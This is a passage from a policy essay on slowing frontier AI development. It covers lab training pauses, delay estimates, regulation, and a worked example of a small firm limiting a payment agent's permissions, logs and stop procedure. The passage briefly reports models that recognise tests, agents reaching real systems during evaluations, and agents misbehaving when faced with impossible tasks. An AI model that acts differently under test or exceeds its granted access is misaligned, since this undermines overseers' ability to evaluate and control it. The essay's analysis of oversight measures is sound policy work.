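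Some recent decisions already follow this policy. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. In August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to gather "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The American government has also intervened. In June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh's (2026) *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*.

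Good evidence about agents' safety is scarce. Anthropic's tests gave little warning about Mythos 5, and newer models increasingly recognise tests. A strict regulator might therefore hold back a safe and useful agent for lack of proof, while a lenient one might approve a dangerous agent that did well in tests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature. He still wants governments to have the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

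A regulator also needs a way to enforce its rules. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to Amodei's comparison between METR's monitoring of Anthropic and the supervision of banks. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, but METR can't penalise anyone.

Amodei also wants to keep ordinary liability, so that a company that follows the rules but fails to take reasonable care still has to pay for the harm. This would give developers a reason to look for dangers that the official tests miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own, because it works best for harms small enough for the company to pay for.

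### Delay development

A delay gives developers time to fix their controls before they have to use them on more capable systems. Anthropic distinguishes between slowing down one company, which that company can do alone, and slowing down the whole field, which needs governments and competitors to agree.

Anthropic and OpenAI both voluntarily slowed training in the summer. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Both kept selling agents, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, about two weeks after announcing its slowdown. That month its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to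 slow the AI race* (2026).

Extra time doesn't help if a company works on the wrong problem. In April, before any of these incidents came to light, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, privacy and reliability, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. It tightened many of its own systems but concedes that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, where its agents were getting into real systems.

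A company that pauses alone also lets its rivals catch up, which is why employees of leading AI companies asked the American government for help. Their "Pacing the Frontier" letter, published on 28 July, drew more than 1,200 signatures. It asked the government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. This did not commit them to slowing down immediately, since the letter asked for the ability to slow down and set no date.

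Amodei went further in September and called for a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had disagreed two days earlier, and that the US and Chinese governments didn't take up the idea.

### What Anthropic's November measures would delay

In his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei turned the idea into company policy. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if necessary. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic has also moved more than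 100 technical staff to safety work. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve the capabilities of future ones.

Amodei calls the six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because, he says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

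Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, gives a much smaller estimate, with a median delay to dangerous capabilities of 2 to 3 days. The estimate assumes that the rest of Anthropic's research and development continues while pretraining waits. Researchers can keep improving their methods and training existing models, so they lose very little time overall. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

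This estimate covers only how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, and leaves out whatever Anthropic achieves in the meantime. Even if they arrive only three days later, Amodei's six-week delay could be well worth having if the company uses it to fix a serious weakness in its security, but it will have achieved very little if the company fixes nothing.

The 14-day wait would probably matter more if companies kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. In the table, the first two columns of delays come from Lifland, and the last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The second row is based on the longer wait that Amodei proposes for legislation.

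| Wait before a new model can help build its successors | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days (60 for superintelligence) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The gains are modest because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their broad agreement doesn't independently confirm them.

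A stricter measure would cap the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year. They don't think a year is enough, and would use the time to negotiate something more durable.

Critics who want a full stop find Anthropic's measures almost irrelevant. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares them to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming only if the negotiations failed. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks developers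 can build AI safely.

Delay therefore postpones the benefits and, more importantly, might let someone less careful take the lead. Commercial pressure also makes voluntary delay seem hard to sustain. Karpf pointed out in September that Amodei's worries hadn't led him to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing, which went ahead in November.

### One small firm under the four policies

Suppose a furniture workshop with eight employees and $60,000 in the bank wants an agent to answer its email and pay its suppliers. It receives 40 invoices a week, each of which takes someone five minutes to check and pay. In the last column of the table, the firm delays by withholding new powers from the agent until better controls exist.

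| | Deploy and correct | Narrow permissions | Evidence first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Every mailbox and the owner's bank login | One shared inbox and the agent's own bank credential | The same, but payments begin only after a trial | One shared inbox, with no access to the bank |
| Spending limit | The whole balance | $1,000 a payment and $3,000 a day, to existing suppliers | Nothing during the trial, then the narrow limits | Nothing |
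| Human approval | None beforehand | New suppliers, changed bank details and larger sums | Every payment during the trial | Every email and payment |
| Logs | A bank statement, read monthly | A record the agent can't edit, read each working day | The same, plus every mistake in the trial | Drafts, with the staff's corrections |
| Stop procedure | The owner changes the password | Anyone in the office can cancel the agent's credential | Staff must have stopped the agent in a rehearsal | Staff close its access to the inbox |

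Under the first policy, the agent saves the firm 200 minutes a week, but one convincing false invoice could cost the firm everything in the account. The procedure for stopping the agent is also poor, because changing the password locks out the bookkeeper too, and nobody can change it while the owner is on a plane.

Suppose that, with narrow permissions, a person has to handle four of the 40 invoices, which takes 20 minutes a week, and reading the log takes another 25. The firm still saves more than two and a half hours a week. The agent could misspend at most $3,000 before the next working day's check, or $9,000 over a weekend. That money would go to suppliers the firm already knows, who would probably return most of it. The firm may not be able to arrange this yet, because several large banks don't let outside agents make payments.

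Cancelling the credential won't recall a payment already sent, so the stop procedure should include the bank's phone number. The agent's instructions should also allow it to leave an invoice unpaid and ask for help. Otherwise, a locked supplier portal could become the kind of impossible task that led agents to misbehave in the summer.

The third policy exposes a problem of numbers. If an agent handles n payments in a trial without a mistake, and the payments are independent, the firm can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about

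3 ÷ n

A four-week trial covers 160 payments, so even if the agent makes no mistakes, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.9%, or one wrong payment every nine or ten days. If the company that sells the agent pooled 30,000 error-free payments from many customers, that upper limit would fall to 0.01%, or about one mistake in five years for this firm. The firm should therefore ask the seller for such figures and use its own trial mainly to rehearse the stop procedure. Ordinary invoices are also a poor test of how the agent handles fraud, so somebody should include a few false ones.

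If the workshop delays, it loses the time the agent would have saved, about 134 hours a year compared with narrow permissions. A delay at Anthropic or OpenAI would not change anything in the table. The workshop would keep using today's agent, with its faults, and wait longer for the next one. Most international proposals for a halt would also leave today's agents in use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would stop dangerous advances but keep current, safe applications available. Slowing frontier development and limiting today's agents are therefore separate decisions, and a company that has done one still has to do the other.

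### How much weight should a forecast carry?

Forecasters disagree enormously about how soon agents could do catastrophic harm, but many decisions don't depend on who is right. A precaution is worth taking on average if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of the harm without the precaution, r is the share of the loss the precaution would prevent, L is the size of the loss, and C is what the precaution costs, including the benefits given up.

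At $40 an hour for staff time, the workshop's 45 minutes a week of approvals and log-reading costs $1,560 a year. Narrow permissions cut the worst loss by 85%, from $60,000 to $9,000. These safeguards pay for themselves if the yearly chance of losing everything is above about 3%, so the owner doesn't need to know whether it is 5% or 30%.

Someone who thinks Christiano's forecast is far too pessimistic, and puts the risk of losing control of AI within a year at 0.1%, might still accept a costly precaution, since L could include everyone's future. It is harder to agree on r. A six-week delay might reduce the risk considerably if it leads to better security, but r could be negative if the delay mainly lets a less careful rival take the lead. People who forecast catastrophe and favor a delay therefore need to show that the delay would help, as well as showing that the danger is real.

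Averages are also a poor guide to losses that nobody can undo. A firm can recover from a bad month and change its rules, but the deploy-and-correct policy fails if a mistake removes the ability to correct anything. Altman accepts this in principle, since Sunil reports that he called a 10% risk of AI killing people by the end of the decade unacceptable and insisted that OpenAI wouldn't take it. Christiano gives a similar figure for the risk of losing control within a year. Losing control isn't the same as people dying, but the two men seem to disagree more about how large the risk is than about how much risk is tolerable.

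The limits should also depend on who bears the loss. The workshop's owner can reasonably risk her own $9,000. She has less right to risk her customers' addresses, and a developer has even less right to risk the servers of a company that doesn't know about its test. When the loss falls on outsiders, a forecast of harm should carry more weight before anything has gone wrong, because the people making the decision have too little reason to be careful.

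Competition makes it harder to justify one company acting alone on a forecast, and it strengthens the case for common rules. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI's leaders that progress may soon require a slowdown, though no company can risk starting one alone. Cotra told Axios that the solution is rules that everyone agrees on and somebody enforces "uniformly and fairly". Such rules take time to prepare, so waiting for a disaster before starting would be a mistake even for people who think one unlikely.

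Forecasts also change quickly. Many people revised theirs in November after a single METR report (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). That is a reason to build the means of slowing down now and to tie their use to agreed warning signs, roughly as the July letter asked.

A developer can withdraw a faulty agent that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The decision to release one should therefore be based on evidence gathered beforehand. Delays at the leading companies also don't remove copies already in circulation. Marcus (2026) argues in *Breaking news* that even a complete stop to frontier development would leave serious problems from the misuse of existing models. Spending limits and separate credentials still help, because they don't depend on which model an agent uses.

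Delaying deployment does more harm in some cases than in others. If the workshop waits six weeks for safer payments, it loses about 15 hours of work and can still have the benefit afterwards. If a model that would have helped find a new medicine is delayed by six weeks, people could die who would otherwise have lived. But most of what Dots and Muse offer today is more like handling the workshop's invoices than finding a medicine, so asking them to get approval before they pay someone new or delete something would sacrifice very little.
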